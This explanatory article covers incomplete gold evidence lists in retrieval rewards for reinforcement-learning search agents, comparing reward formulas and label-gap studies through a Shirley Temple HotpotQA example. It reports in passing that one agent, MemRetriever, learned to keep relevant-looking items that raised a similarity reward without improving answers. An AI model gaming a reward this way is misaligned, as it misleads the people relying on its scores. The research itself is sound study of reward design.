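# Incomplete gold evidence lists in the training of search agents

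## How search agents are trained and what a gold evidence list is

A search agent is a language model that answers a question by sending queries to a search tool, reading the results and querying again until it can write an answer. Developers often train these agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a question, a program scores the attempt, and the training procedure makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. In many systems the score depends only on the final answer. Other systems also give points for finding documents on a gold evidence list, which is the set of documents that annotators or an automated pipeline marked in advance as the evidence for a question. Such a list can leave out documents that support the answer equally well. An agent may get no points for finding one of these, and over many questions this could teach it to prefer some sources over others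 that are just as good.

### From question to answer

Search agents grew out of retrieval-augmented generation, a simpler design in which a system typically retrieves documents once and writes its answer from them. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes search agents by their repeated interaction, since they can use earlier results to refine their queries.

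*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the loop that many later projects use as a baseline. The model writes some reasoning and then a query between special markers. When the software detects the closing marker, it runs the query and inserts the results into the text. The model then continues with another query or a final answer. If it produces neither, the software inserts an instruction to rethink. A fixed limit on the number of actions prevents the loop from running indefinitely.

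One question in HotpotQA, a collection of about 113,000 questions written from Wikipedia, asks which government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. To answer it, the agent first has to find out that the actress was Shirley Temple, and then that Temple served as Chief of Protocol of the United States. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) prints the question with one document for each step, and the text of the two documents matches the openings of the Wikipedia articles on the 1945 film (W1) and on Temple (W2). In this example, W1 and W2 make up the gold list, and "Chief of Protocol" is the reference answer.

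### Several attempts, one comparison

During training, the model attempts each question several times. Because it samples its words at random, one attempt may start with a query about the film and another with a query about the character. Jin and colleagues give each attempt a reward of 1 if its final answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

A raw score of 1 or 0 gives no hint of whether the attempt was good for that question, which might be very easy or nearly impossible. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, deals with this by comparing the attempts with one another. Each attempt gets an advantage:

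A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are calculated over all attempts at that question. Suppose three attempts earn 1, 0.5 and 0, as they might if the reward gives partial credit for overlapping words. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, 0 and −1. The update makes the text of the best attempt more probable and the text of the worst less probable, without pushing the middle one either way.

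That calculation uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of attempts. Dividing by the full number gives about 0.41 instead and scales the advantages up to +1.22 and −1.22. The choice of divisor never changes an advantage's sign. *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice, the size of the group and the diversity of the rewards among the factors that affect how variable the estimate is.

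The formula has side effects that matter once documents earn points. If all attempts score the same, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to learning. Because of the division, only relative differences count, so rewards of 0.1, 0.05 and 0 yield the same +1, 0 and −1 as before (ignoring a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). A small bonus can therefore produce a full-sized update if the attempts tie on everything else. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out a related bias towards questions on which nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail. With five attempts, a lone success has an advantage of about 1.79, while each of three successes gets 0.73.

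In the basic version, every word the model writes in an attempt, including its queries and final answer, gets that attempt's advantage. Jin and colleagues exclude the pasted search results from the update because the model did not write them.

### Outcome reward and retrieval reward

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. *ARBOR* (2026) calls this the dominant approach, argues that it leaves the search process unsupervised, and proposes scoring that process.

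One attempt at the Temple question finds W1, learns who the actress was and then runs out of actions. Another never gets past the stage play. Both give a wrong answer and score zero, although the first had half of the evidence. The main reason *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives for adding a second signal is that, when every attempt in the group fails, the outcome reward does not distinguish the half-successful search from the hopeless one.

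An outcome reward also marks down good searches when the agent goes on to answer wrongly. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) describes this as a credit assignment problem, because after a wrong answer it is often unclear whether the search failed or the model failed to use what the search had found. *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a manual analysis of 200 HotpotQA questions. In the largest remaining class of errors, the agent it proposes already had the answer or its supporting evidence available. An outcome reward can also mark up searches that found nothing. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) examined 3,321 training questions whose gold documents were missing from the searchable collection, and their agent still answered 1,697 of them correctly at least once. They suspect that it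 mostly guessed from memory, but some of those answers may equally have come from pages that nobody had listed as evidence.

A retrieval reward depends on which documents the agent retrieved or read. Developers normally add it to the outcome reward. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, a model with about 4 billion parameters reached an average answer score of 51.25 out of 100 with the outcome reward alone. Adding a bonus for retrieving annotated evidence to the attempt's total reward raised the score to 52.64, and crediting the bonus to the query that found the evidence raised it to 54.34. On 1,200 separate questions, the number for which the agent found none of the evidence fell from 616 to 551.

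These gains are real but modest, and not every study finds them. Zhao and colleagues compared a plain outcome reward with three methods that credit individual steps, and the plain reward performed best in three of five settings. But none of the three methods scores documents against a gold list. One, for instance, rewards a search for raising the model's probability of producing the right answer. The comparison gives reason to doubt step-by-step credit in general, but it doesn't test how well gold lists work.

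### Where a gold list comes from

To build *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) used software that picked a Wikipedia article whose first paragraph links to another article, then showed both first paragraphs to a paid worker. The worker wrote a question that needed both paragraphs and marked the sentences that establish the answer. For a smaller share of questions, the software drew two similar things from a list, such as two bands, and the worker wrote a question comparing them. Nobody searched the rest of Wikipedia or the web for other pages with the same facts as part of this procedure.

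That hardly mattered for the original purpose of Yang and colleagues, who wanted systems that could explain their answers. In one of their two tests, the system received only ten paragraphs, two gold and eight distractors. Researchers have since used the same annotations to train search agents. For HotpotQA questions, *SEEDS* (2026), a method for training agents to choose which search results to open, counts a document as positive if its title matches one of the annotated titles.

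Automated pipelines tend to have the same gap. Huang and colleagues generated 14,000 questions by chaining facts from a database. Each fact was tied to a Wikipedia sentence that mentions both of the things it connects, and the passage that supplied the fact became the required evidence. With either workers or software, the list records where the question came from, and neither procedure checks whether other pages could answer it.

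In the Temple example, one such page is *Shirley Jane Temple Black* (O2), an entry in the US Department of State's online historical database. It lists her appointment as Chief of Protocol on July 1, 1976 and its end on January 21, 1977. O2 does not mention her films, so the agent must recognise the actress by name, which is easy with such a distinctive name. Although O2 is not on the gold list, it is as good a source as W2 for the second fact, and arguably a better one, because it comes from the department that employed her.

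### What the scores measure

Information retrieval, the field that studies search engines, has long used relevance judgments, which are decisions, usually made by people, about whether a document is relevant to a query. Most collections are too large to judge in full. The one that Huang and colleagues search contains more than 29 million passages, and almost all of them go unjudged for any one question. A gold list contains only the positive judgments, so it doesn't show whether an unlisted page was rejected or never examined.

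Two standard measures use such a list. Recall is the share of listed documents that the agent retrieved, and precision is the share of retrieved documents that are on the list. Suppose an agent opens W1, O2 and a cinema listing that contains neither fact. Against the gold list, its recall is one half and its precision is one third, even though it found both facts and two of its three pages were useful.

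Coverage is the share of the required evidence that the agent has retrieved. It is the more natural measure for a search agent, which needs one good page for each fact, not every relevant page. But a program still has to recognise the evidence, and if it recognises only listed pages, coverage in this case is also one half.

This makes some published figures hard to interpret. Zhao and colleagues found that recall against annotated documents fell from 41.73% to 37.23% after training with the plain outcome reward. The trained agent may have searched less well, or it may have reached more pages like O2, but we can't tell which from the recall figure alone.

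O2 is a false negative, meaning a valid document that earns no credit because it is not on the gold list. A false positive is a document that earns credit although it does not support the needed fact. For example, some rewards credit any document that contains the answer string, and Huang and colleagues warn that the string can appear in an unrelated passage. A biography of another Chief of Protocol would earn credit under such a reward even if it never mentioned Temple.

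### Four kinds of valid alternative

A valid alternative is a document that is not on the gold list but supports the needed fact as well as a gold document does. The term covers quite different cases.

The simplest case is a copy of a gold page. One mirror site carries the Wikipedia article *Shirley Temple* at a different address, and the opening paragraph mentions the protocol post, as in W2. A program that compares web addresses would not match the copy to the gold page, but one that compares titles or text probably would.

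O2 is an independent source for the same fact, as is The Christian Science Monitor's news article *Shirley Temple Black*, which reports that President Ford appointed her chief of protocol in 1976. Both pages share little wording with W2, so a program can credit them only by comparing meaning. Other sources are only partly independent. *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* reproduces a run on this question in which the top search result, ranked above W1, was a passage from Wikipedia's article on the stage play. The passage names Temple as the film's Corliss Archer, which is all the first step requires. Both pages are on Wikipedia, but only W1 is on the gold list.

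An agent can also reach the same answer by a different chain of facts. *Kiss and Tell* had a sequel in 1949, and the article on the sequel names Temple as Corliss Archer. An agent could start there, check that the same actress played the part in the first film, and then look up her government career. The article on the sequel is a sound step in this chain, but even a careful check for "the same fact as W1" would reject it because it does not directly establish who starred in the first film.

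Finally, a document may support a different answer that is also right. The question asks for a government position, and Temple held several. O2 lists her as ambassador to Ghana from 1974 to 1976 and to Czechoslovakia from 1989 to 1992. An agent that finds a page on the Ghana posting and answers "ambassador to Ghana" has answered the question as worded, but its answer does not match "Chief of Protocol", so it scores zero on the outcome reward as well. Dropping retrieval rewards would end the penalties for finding copies, independent sources and other routes to the reference answer, but it would not fix this error, which is in the answer key.

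## How retrieval rewards score a page that is not on the list

Two attempts at the Temple question can both reach the correct answer, "Chief of Protocol", by reading different pages. The W2 attempt reads W1, the article on the film, and W2, the article on Temple. The O2 attempt reads W1 and O2, the State Department's entry on her. An outcome reward scores the two attempts equally, but a retrieval reward usually scores the W2 attempt higher because W2 is on the gold list and O2 is not.

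A reward formula can withhold credit for O2, so that reading it leaves the score unchanged, or penalise it, so that reading it lowers the score. Under a penalty, an agent that already remembers the answer scores higher if it doesn't open O2. Withholding credit doesn't create this incentive in the raw score, but GRPO compares attempts with one another, so an attempt that reads O2 can still end up below average.

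Most of the systems below search a Wikipedia collection during training, so they would never retrieve O2. The scores for O2 show what each formula would do with a wider collection. But Wikipedia also contains valid alternatives, such as the article on the stage play, which can replace W1. In a third attempt, the play attempt, the agent reads that article and then W2, and also answers correctly.

### Coverage of the listed passages

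Huang and colleagues break each training question into subquestions and attach one or more Wikipedia passages to each. A subquestion counts as covered once the agent has retrieved every passage attached to it:

coverage = covered subquestions / all subquestions

The simpler of their two schemes adds a quarter of this to the answer score:

reward = answer score + 0.25 × coverage

The W2 attempt covers both subquestions and earns 1.25. The O2 attempt covers one and earns 1.125. It would have earned the same by reading W1 and recalling the rest from memory, so this rule withholds credit but does not penalise the attempt.

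Retrieved text matches a list entry only if it comes from the same paragraph of the same Wikipedia page and includes the start of a marked mention of the subquestion's answer. If the list contains the opening paragraph of W2, a later paragraph that mentions the protocol post earns no more than O2 does.

The loss is larger when a single subquestion has two listed passages. For example, "Which university did both person A and person B attend?" has one passage for each person. An agent that finds the listed passage for A and a good unlisted page for B gets no credit, even for the listed passage. About 18% of the subquestions in Huang and colleagues' data have this form.

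The gap also depends on how much weight coverage gets. *$S^3$-R1* (2026) weights the two parts equally, with reward = (exact match + recall of the listed documents) / 2. The W2 attempt earns 1.00 and the O2 attempt 0.75, so the gap is 0.25 rather than 0.125. An agent that reads the play article and O2, neither of them listed, and answers correctly earns 0.5, the same as an agent that reads W1 and W2 and then answers incorrectly.

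Huang and colleagues chose the weight of 0.25 partly to rule out such ties, since a fully correct answer then always earns a higher reward than a completely wrong one. They also recalculated the rewards of saved attempts with several weights. With a stricter version of coverage, a weight of 0.25 reversed the order of only 0.57% of the pairs whose answer scores differed, and a weight of 1 reversed 1.99%. At these weights, the list mostly affects the ranking of attempts that answer equally well, such as W2 and O2.

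*Can David Beat Goliath?* (Han, Jung and colleagues, 2026) uses the same equal weighting of answer and recall to train small models on ordinary graphics cards. If no attempt in a group reaches the maximum reward, its method, DAVID-GRPO, takes the best one, rewinds it to the last search that added listed evidence and samples new endings from there. Suppose the best attempt in a group is the O2 attempt, which is correct and well sourced but scores only 0.75. DAVID-GRPO treats it as unfinished, rewinds it to the point just after W1 and tries again. If one of the new endings finds W2 and answers correctly, it replaces the worst attempt in the group.

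Han and colleagues found that groups in which no attempt retrieved any listed document made up only 0.88% of the total. This suggests that the agent could reach the listed documents, but it does not show how many attempts found good pages outside the lists.

### When later steps depend on earlier ones

Huang and colleagues also tested a stricter version, dependency coverage, in which a covered subquestion earns credit only if the subquestions it depends on have earned credit too. In one of their examples, the question is which dynasty the father of a Burmese king belonged to. An agent's first search found the king and the dynasty but not the listed passage that names the father. Plain coverage gives the agent 2/3, while dependency coverage gives it 1/3 until a later search finds that passage.

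Dependency coverage is meant to reward progress along the chain of reasoning. But when the agent fills an early step from an unlisted page, the reward treats that step as missing and gives no credit for any later step. In the play attempt, the agent identifies Temple from the play article, which is not on the list, and then reads W2, which is. Plain coverage is 1/2, for a total of 1.125. Dependency coverage is 0 because the attempt does not include W1, and the total drops to 1.00. In a four-step chain, one unlisted page at the first step would cut plain coverage from 1 to 3/4 and dependency coverage from 1 to 0.

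In practice the two versions rarely diverged. Plain coverage was higher at some point in 310 of 7,680 training attempts, or about 4%.

### Finding the answer in the text

Huang and colleagues tested a third signal, answer match, which needs no list of documents. It is 1 once any retrieved document contains the reference answer or an accepted variant, and 0 until then. W2 and O2 both contain "Chief of Protocol", so with the same weight of 0.25, both attempts earn 1.25.

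The drawback of this equality is that W1 earns nothing, because it doesn't contain the final answer. An attempt that identifies Temple and then runs out of searches therefore earns no more than one that never identifies her. The rule also allows false positives, and it still depends on the answer key, so a page about Temple's posting to Ghana earns nothing unless it also mentions the protocol post.

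The evidence on whether such a bonus helps is mixed. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) added a similar string check to the outcome reward with a weight of 0.1, and Huang and colleagues describe the gains it reports as limited. The study suggests that the outcome reward may be enough, because a search that finds the right page also makes a correct answer more likely, and that the string check may constrain the agent's search path too much. Huang and colleagues got clearly better results from answer match, especially when they credited it to individual queries.

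### Similarity to the listed text

A reward can also give partial credit to pages that resemble a gold document. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *StepSearch*, score each search as follows:

search reward = information gain − share of retrieved documents that are repeats

The program calculates the gain by comparing each retrieved document with each gold document using TF-IDF cosine similarity, which measures how much the words in two texts overlap and gives more weight to rare words. The similarity is 1 for identical texts and 0 for texts with no words in common. The program records the highest similarity so far for each gold document, and the gain is the average increase in these values.

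Each search is rewarded only for the increase in best similarity, so an attempt's gains add up to the average of its final best similarities to the gold documents. This total is a graded form of coverage. The W2 attempt reaches 1 for both gold documents, so its gains total 1.00. If O2 has a similarity of 0.3 to W2, and W1 is less similar to W2 than that, the O2 attempt's gains total (1 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.65. A mirror copy of W2 would score almost as high as W2.

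O2 gets this credit for its wording, whether or not it contains the fact. A fan page that covers only Temple's film career might share more words with W2 than a bare list of diplomatic appointments does. The fan page would then score higher, even though it doesn't answer the question.

Jiang, Li and Li (2026), in *MemRetriever*, trained an agent to retrieve facts from stored conversations. They first rewarded it for keeping items that resembled the gold evidence, measured by word overlap and similarity of meaning. The agent learned to keep many items that looked relevant but lacked the key facts. The reward kept rising, but the answers did not improve to match. The team then switched to a rule based on coverage.

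Besides its list of documents, StepSearch has a list of reference queries that a language model wrote for each subquestion. It gives the agent points when its queries share words with the reference queries. A query aimed at State Department records could therefore lose points before the search tool returns anything.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless report that their 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model answered 34.5% of HotpotQA questions with an exact match, while the comparable Search-R1 model answered 30.4%. But the two models also differed in their training questions and in the bonus for queries, so it is hard to say how much the similarity reward contributed.

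Han and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison, in which they continued training one partly trained 1.5-billion-parameter model with different rewards. The average exact-match score over six test sets was 16.5 with the outcome reward alone, 13.6 with StepSearch's similarity reward, 19.0 with a reward for retrieving the document that contains the answer, and 20.0 with coverage. When they repeated the training of their full method three times, the standard deviation of its average score was 1.7, so coverage's one-point lead over the answer-document reward means little. The lower score with the similarity reward is more convincing, at least for a small model with a small training budget.

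### Penalties for unlisted pages

Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *GRASP*, train an agent whose searches return single sentences. The agent can then open the full paragraph around a sentence, and the reward compares the paragraphs it opened with the gold ones. The measure is F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × gold paragraphs opened / (all paragraphs opened + all gold paragraphs)

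The total reward is the answer score plus 0.7 × F1, plus two smaller terms for using both search tools well and for finishing quickly. The totals below leave out these two terms, which are assumed to be equal for all attempts. The W2 attempt receives 1.70. The O2 attempt has an F1 of 2 × 1 / (2 + 2) = 0.5 and receives 1.35.

An agent that opens only W1 and relies on memory for the rest has an F1 of 2/3 and gets a reward of about 1.47. Opening O2 to check its memory would lower that reward by about 0.12. If an agent has opened W1 and W2 and then opens O2 for a second source, its reward drops from 1.70 to 1.56. Only an agent that never opens a gold paragraph can open unlisted ones without lowering its reward, because its F1 is zero either way.

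Gandhi and colleagues want to keep irrelevant text out of the model's limited context window, so their formula treats every paragraph that is not gold as a distractor. That may be nearly true of the ten paragraphs that HotpotQA supplies for a question. But their agent searches a pool built from the paragraphs of all the training questions, and a paragraph supplied for another question may contain the same fact as a gold one.

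Han and colleagues tested this kind of penalty by replacing recall with F1 in their own reward and training again. The average exact-match score fell from 22.0 to 14.8, with losses on all six test sets. On HotpotQA, the agent went from 3.05 searches per question to 1.23. The share of questions for which it found every listed document fell from 31.6% to 15.1%, while precision rose from 28.2% to 39.1%. Their explanation is that the agent learned to search less because another search may bring back documents outside the list, which lowers F1 even when the agent still lacks evidence it needs.

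Yet Gandhi and colleagues use F1 and report better retrieval and better answers than their baselines. The results probably differ because the two teams count different things. Han and colleagues counted every document that the search tool returned, so every search risked a lower reward. In GRASP, the agent can look at any number of sentences without penalty and risks a lower reward only when it opens a paragraph. Neither experiment separates pages like O2 from useless ones, and both formulas score them the same way.

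*SEEDS* sets explicit prices. Its agent sees short previews of the search results and chooses which documents to open. On top of 1 point for an exactly matching answer, the reward contains:

- +0.15 for each new positive document that the agent opens
- −0.05 for each negative document that it opens
- −0.15 for each positive document that it saw in a preview but never opened, if its answer is wrong

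The total bonus cannot go above 0.6 or below −0.6. For HotpotQA, documents with an annotated title are positive, other documents that contain the answer are neutral, and the rest are negative. O2 would be neutral, so the W2 attempt earns 1.30 and the O2 attempt 1.15. Credit is again withheld from the O2 attempt, but it avoids a penalty because O2 is neutral rather than negative.

The protection does not cover pages for intermediate steps. The play article is unlikely to mention Temple's later career, so it would normally count as negative. It lowers the reward by 0.05, whereas W1 raises it by 0.15, and the play attempt ends at 1.10. For questions from Natural Questions, the other training set, any document that contains the answer is positive, so a page like O2 would earn the full 0.15 instead of nothing.

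The agent did learn to open documents labeled positive. On HotpotQA, it opened 42% of the visible ones at the start of training and 88% near the end. *SEEDS* reports that the trained version raised the average exact-match score from 37.1 to 39.3, with mixed results across test sets. Training also rewarded correct answers and had the agent imitate a larger model, so this gain does not isolate the effect of the opening bonus.

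Two other designs also score how the agent searches or prunes its evidence. *DynaSearcher* (2025) rewards recall of the relevant documents and adds a penalty based on the number of searches and the annotated number of steps. An agent that reaches Temple through the film's 1949 sequel needs an extra search, so it could lose points for that search as well as for the unlisted page. In MemRetriever, the agent earns 0.1 for each item it deletes from its evidence, up to 0.3, as long as no gold fact is lost. Deleting O2 is reasonable if W2 is also in the collection. If O2 is the only support for the answer, and the program counts only listed items as support, deleting it still earns 0.1, and the separate reward for the final answer has to correct the mistake.

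For the three attempts, all with the correct answer, the exact scores are:

| Reward | W1 and W2 | W1 and O2 | Play article and W2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer + 0.25 × coverage | 1.25 | 1.125 | 1.125 |
| Answer + 0.25 × dependency coverage | 1.25 | 1.125 | 1.00 |
| Answer + 0.25 × answer match | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Average of exact match and recall | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Answer + 0.7 × F1 of paragraphs opened | 1.70 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
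| Exact match + prices for opening documents | 1.30 | 1.15 | 1.10 |

### How well a gold list can work

Huang and colleagues' experiment is the best case for gold lists because it compares several signals under the same conditions and finds that all of them help. They trained Qwen3-4B on the 14,000 generated questions, which take one to four steps to answer. The model made five attempts at each question, and each query returned three passages from a 2019 copy of Wikipedia. They tested it on 3,197 questions from seven public datasets.

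Each signal was tried both as a bonus on the total reward and as credit for individual queries. In the second case, the words of a query get extra credit based on how much new evidence the query found compared with queries at the same step of other attempts. This credit can be negative, so if another attempt's second query finds W2, the query that found O2 can lose credit even though it found what was needed.

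The average answer scores, measured as F1 on the words of the answer, were:

| Signal | Added to the total | Credited to each query |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 52.64 | 54.34 |
| Dependency coverage | 52.82 | 52.96 |
| Answer match | 52.66 | 53.51 |

The outcome reward alone reached 51.25. When the retrieval signal is added to the total, the choice of signal makes almost no difference. When it is applied to each query, coverage does better, but answer match still achieves nearly three quarters of coverage's gain without any list of documents. Coverage has the advantage on multi-step questions, where it scored 51.07 against 49.33 for answer match. On single-step questions, answer match was marginally better, at 58.03 against 57.88. This would be expected if the gold list helps by crediting pages like W1, which a check for the final answer misses.

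A further test suggests that the gain comes partly from crediting the right query. When Huang and colleagues shuffled the coverage credit among queries at the same step of different attempts, the score fell from 54.34 to 52.22. That is still about one point above the score with the outcome reward alone, so roughly a third of the gain remained.

The agent also retrieved more of the listed evidence. On the 1,200 separate questions, average coverage rose from 27.5% to 32.0%, and the number of questions with full coverage rose from 142 to 167. Searches per question rose only slightly, from 2.45 to 2.55. At a given level of coverage, the agent did not consistently answer better than before, so most of the improvement seems to come from finding more evidence.

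An incomplete list does little visible harm in the setting that produced these results. The evidence for the training questions came from Wikipedia, which was also the only source the agent could search. An agent that learned to neglect sources like O2 would not score any lower, because none were available.

Alternative passages within Wikipedia could still matter, since a film's director, for instance, is usually named in both the film's article and the director's own. Huang and colleagues report in their appendix that they started with 87,171 questions and removed 168 whose evidence did not properly match the searchable passages, 297 with a shortcut through the chain of facts and 25 that fitted no category. They also confirmed that every subquestion had a passage in the collection, and found 265 of 52,435 evidence records in which no single passage contained a complete mention of the answer.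 These checks cover only the listed passages, not others that support the same fact, so the number of false negatives in the training data is unknown.

One of the paper's examples shows that the problem occurs in practice. The question is where an American historian of film and visual media has been a professor since 1966. The introduction of the article on Robert Rosenstone identifies him and gives the answer, the California Institute of Technology. The agent trained on outcomes alone found this passage on its third search and answered correctly, with a coverage of 0.50. The agent trained with coverage credit found it on its first search. It then searched again, retrieved the listed passage about his career, reached a coverage of 1.00 and gave the same answer.

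## How many valid documents, routes and answers the lists miss

Nobody has counted the valid alternatives missing from the lists for the 14,000 questions on which Huang and colleagues trained their agent. Researchers have checked other collections, and their figures range from about 3% to more than 70%. The range is wide partly because the lists were built in different ways, and partly because some figures are percentages of documents, some of questions and some of failed searches only.

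### How each kind of list gets its gaps

The traditional way to label a large collection is pooling. Several research groups run their search systems on the same queries, the organisers gather the top documents from every ranking, and assessors judge only those. For *NeuCLIRTech* (2026), a test collection for searching Chinese technical documents, assessors judged the top 20 documents of each submitted ranking for the earlier queries and the top 35 for the later ones. Assessors never see a document that every system ranked lower, and the usual scoring treats it as irrelevant. *NeuCLIRBench* (2025), which covers a related collection, therefore looked for queries whose pools had an unusually high share of relevant documents and considered them candidates for removal, because a high share suggests that many more relevant documents lie outside the pool.

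Pooling can take dozens of judgments per query, so pooled collections tend to have few queries. MS MARCO, a Microsoft collection built from questions people typed into Bing, has more than 500,000 training queries and very few labels for each. Arabzadeh, Vtyurina and colleagues (2021) describe the labeling procedure in *Shallow pooling for sparse labels*. Bing retrieved documents for a query, software extracted ten candidate passages from them, and an assessor looked at the ten together and marked one, or occasionally more, that contained an answer. The assessor did not have to find every good passage, or the best one, and never saw the rest of the collection's 8.8 million passages. Of the 6,980 queries in the development set, 94% have a single known relevant passage, and none has more than four. The 94% figure is not an error rate, because some questions may have only one good passage.

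MuSiQue, another collection of multi-step questions, has the same gap as HotpotQA. Each of its questions chains two to four single-step questions, and each step has its own supporting paragraph. This method guarantees one route to the answer but includes no search for others.

Some developers turn these labels directly into rewards. *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) trains a model on MuSiQue questions, each with 20 paragraphs to choose from. The model cites the paragraphs it relied on and earns one point for each step whose labelled paragraph it cites. Steps that a shorter question lacks count as done, and the answer is worth three points:

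reward = (points for four steps + 3 × answer score) / 7

A model that answers a two-step question correctly but cites an unlabelled paragraph for one step gets 6/7, or about 0.86, instead of 1. The score is the same whether that paragraph is useless or contains the same fact as the labelled one. Paragraphs that repeat the fact may be uncommon among 20 preselected ones, but an agent that can search all of Wikipedia has many more chances to find one.

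Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) built the most laborious of these lists for *BrowseComp-Plus*, a test set for search agents. They started from 1,266 hard questions that came with answers but no source pages. They gave OpenAI's o3 model each question and its answer and asked it to find web pages supporting every clue. Fourteen student annotators then spent more than 400 hours checking the pages. They marked the text that justified each clue and decided whether the pages together were enough to answer the question. If not, they searched the web for at least 20 minutes before giving up. After this process, 830 questions remained, with an average of 6.1 evidence documents each. Only the documents that contain the final answer, an average of 2.9 per question, count as "gold" in the benchmark, but a reward could use either group of documents as its gold list.

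This procedure is good at making sure that the evidence is sufficient, but less suited to finding all of it, because once o3 had supplied one good page for a clue, the annotators had no reason to look for a second. Some of the distractors may also be valid evidence. To collect them, Chen, Ma and colleagues had a language model split each question into about seven simpler queries and took up to 100 Google results for each. A simple query about a single clue could easily return another page confirming it, and the researchers describe no human check of these results.

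Other researchers who used the collection have found irregularities in it. Chen, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *From Crawled to Published*, found that the answer to a question typically appears in two documents and sometimes in as many as ten, any one of which is enough. They also point out that nobody can be sure the distractors contribute nothing. Harris, Prasad and Trockman (2026), in *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core*, found a gold document that is repeated word for word in the evidence set, and gold documents that lack the answer.

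Duplicates on a list make recall misleading even when the list is complete. If two listed pages contain the same fact, an agent that opens one of them has the fact it needs, but its recall for that fact is one half. A reward based on recall would then increase if the agent also opened the second page.

### What people find when they check unlisted documents

The best-known spot check comes from RocketQA, a search model trained on MS MARCO. Its developers read unlabelled passages that the model ranked near the top. According to the text that Arabzadeh and colleagues quote, 70% of them were relevant or highly relevant. That figure applies only to the top results of a strong search model, and the share among all unlabelled passages would be close to zero.

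Arabzadeh and colleagues ran a larger test on the whole development set. For each query, they compared the labelled passage with the top passage from a ranking system that was by then only 30th on the MS MARCO leaderboard. The two passages were the same for 1,868 queries and different for 5,112. For each of the 5,112, a paid worker saw both passages in random order, without being told which was which, and chose the one that better answered the question. Workers chose the system's passage 58.6% of the time.

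A single worker's choice is a noisy measure. When the system's top passage was the labelled one, workers compared it with the system's second choice and preferred the labelled passage only 65.7% of the time. The losing passage may also be valid. For a question about the steps of a waltz, the labelled passage described the leader's steps and referred to a diagram that the reader couldn't see, while the system's passage explained the basic step in full. Both are relevant. For "what is ladder move", the labelled passage was about careers and the winning one was about an instruction in industrial programming. Still, the experiment shows that the labelled passage can't be assumed to be the best one, even though a reward based on the list would treat it as the only valid one.

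In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) counted the alternative evidence for each question about long documents such as company reports. They broke each question into the facts it requires and searched for other places that establish the same fact. They counted a place as a strict copy only if it gave the same value for the same thing, so "about a third" did not count as a copy of 33%. One question asks what share of voters had seen more mudslinging than in past elections. The benchmark lists a chart on page 7, but the answer, 92%, also appears in the text of page 7 and twice on page 34.

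In the MMLongBench-Doc benchmark, 19.5% of the 154 test questions to which the method applied had at least one strict copy outside the gold list. In MMDocRAG, another benchmark, the system chooses from 15 retrieved excerpts, and for 28.1% of 196 questions an unlisted excerpt supplied a required fact by itself. The rate depends heavily on the kind of document. Copies were found for 14 of 26 questions about financial reports, which repeat the same figures in several statements, but for only 4% of questions about tutorial slides.

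The language model Claude made these annotations, and two people independently rechecked 60 of the questions. They confirmed nearly all the copies Claude had found. They also found copies in 2 of the 15 questions per benchmark that Claude had marked as having none, so the true rates may be closer to a third, though this estimate is rough because they rechecked so few questions.

Counting copies raises measured search quality much more for questions that have copies than overall. For 46 questions with a copy on a different page, a standard keyword search ranked a listed page first 19.6% of the time and any page with the needed fact first 43.5% of the time. Over all 208 questions, counting copies raised the scores of the four search methods by only 3 to 5 percentage points.

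Two other checks found few omissions. In *MRMR*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) built a collection of expert-level questions with images and had people review the documents that one of the best search models ranked highest. Of the 120 documents checked for knowledge questions, 3 (2.5%) were relevant but unlisted, as were 4 of the 120 (3.3%) checked for questions about theorems.

These percentages are shares of the documents checked, not of the valid ones. If 27 of the 120 documents had been on the list, 3 omissions would mean that the list missed 3 of 30 valid documents, or 10%. The low numbers are still believable, because MRMR was built in a way that avoids several of the usual gaps. Annotators looked for similar questions and labelled documents across them. The team also threw out documents on which the language model and the human experts disagreed, which made up 30% to 60% of candidates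 depending on the field. Most of the remaining documents for the knowledge questions came from a large general collection, where a random document is unlikely to help with a specialist question. Zhang, Gao and colleagues acknowledge that adding more expert documents would make false negatives more likely, and the open web is a much larger addition than the one they had in mind.

The other reassuring result comes from *DocScope* (2026), a benchmark of questions about long documents. Its reviewers found that key evidence pages were rarely missing. But they counted a page as missing only if it held indispensable evidence that the list lacked. They classed other pages that could also support the answer as duplicate evidence. By that standard, the State Department's page O2 is not missing from the Temple question's list, because W2 already supplies the fact. The standard is sensible for deciding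 whether a question can be answered from its listed pages. But duplicates matter for a retrieval reward, because an agent that finds one instead of the listed page loses credit.

### Why the error rate rises as search improves

RocketQA's spot check hints that the better a search system is, the more likely an unlisted document near the top of its ranking is to be valid. Kochergin and Konovalov (2026) measured this directly in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, using 858 questions from RECOR, a collection of 211 conversations.

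If none of the documents a search returns is on the gold list, many evaluations count the search as a failure and treat declining to answer as the model's correct response. Kochergin and Konovalov examined this shortcut by running the same questions through four search methods of increasing quality. A language model, phi-4, then read each set of five documents together with the reference answer and judged whether the documents supported it.

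The first method in the table is a keyword search using only the latest question, and the second adds the earlier conversation. The third combines keyword searches using three versions of the question that a language model has expanded, and the fourth adds a neural search model that compares meanings. The quality score, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when listed documents appear nearer the top of the first ten results.

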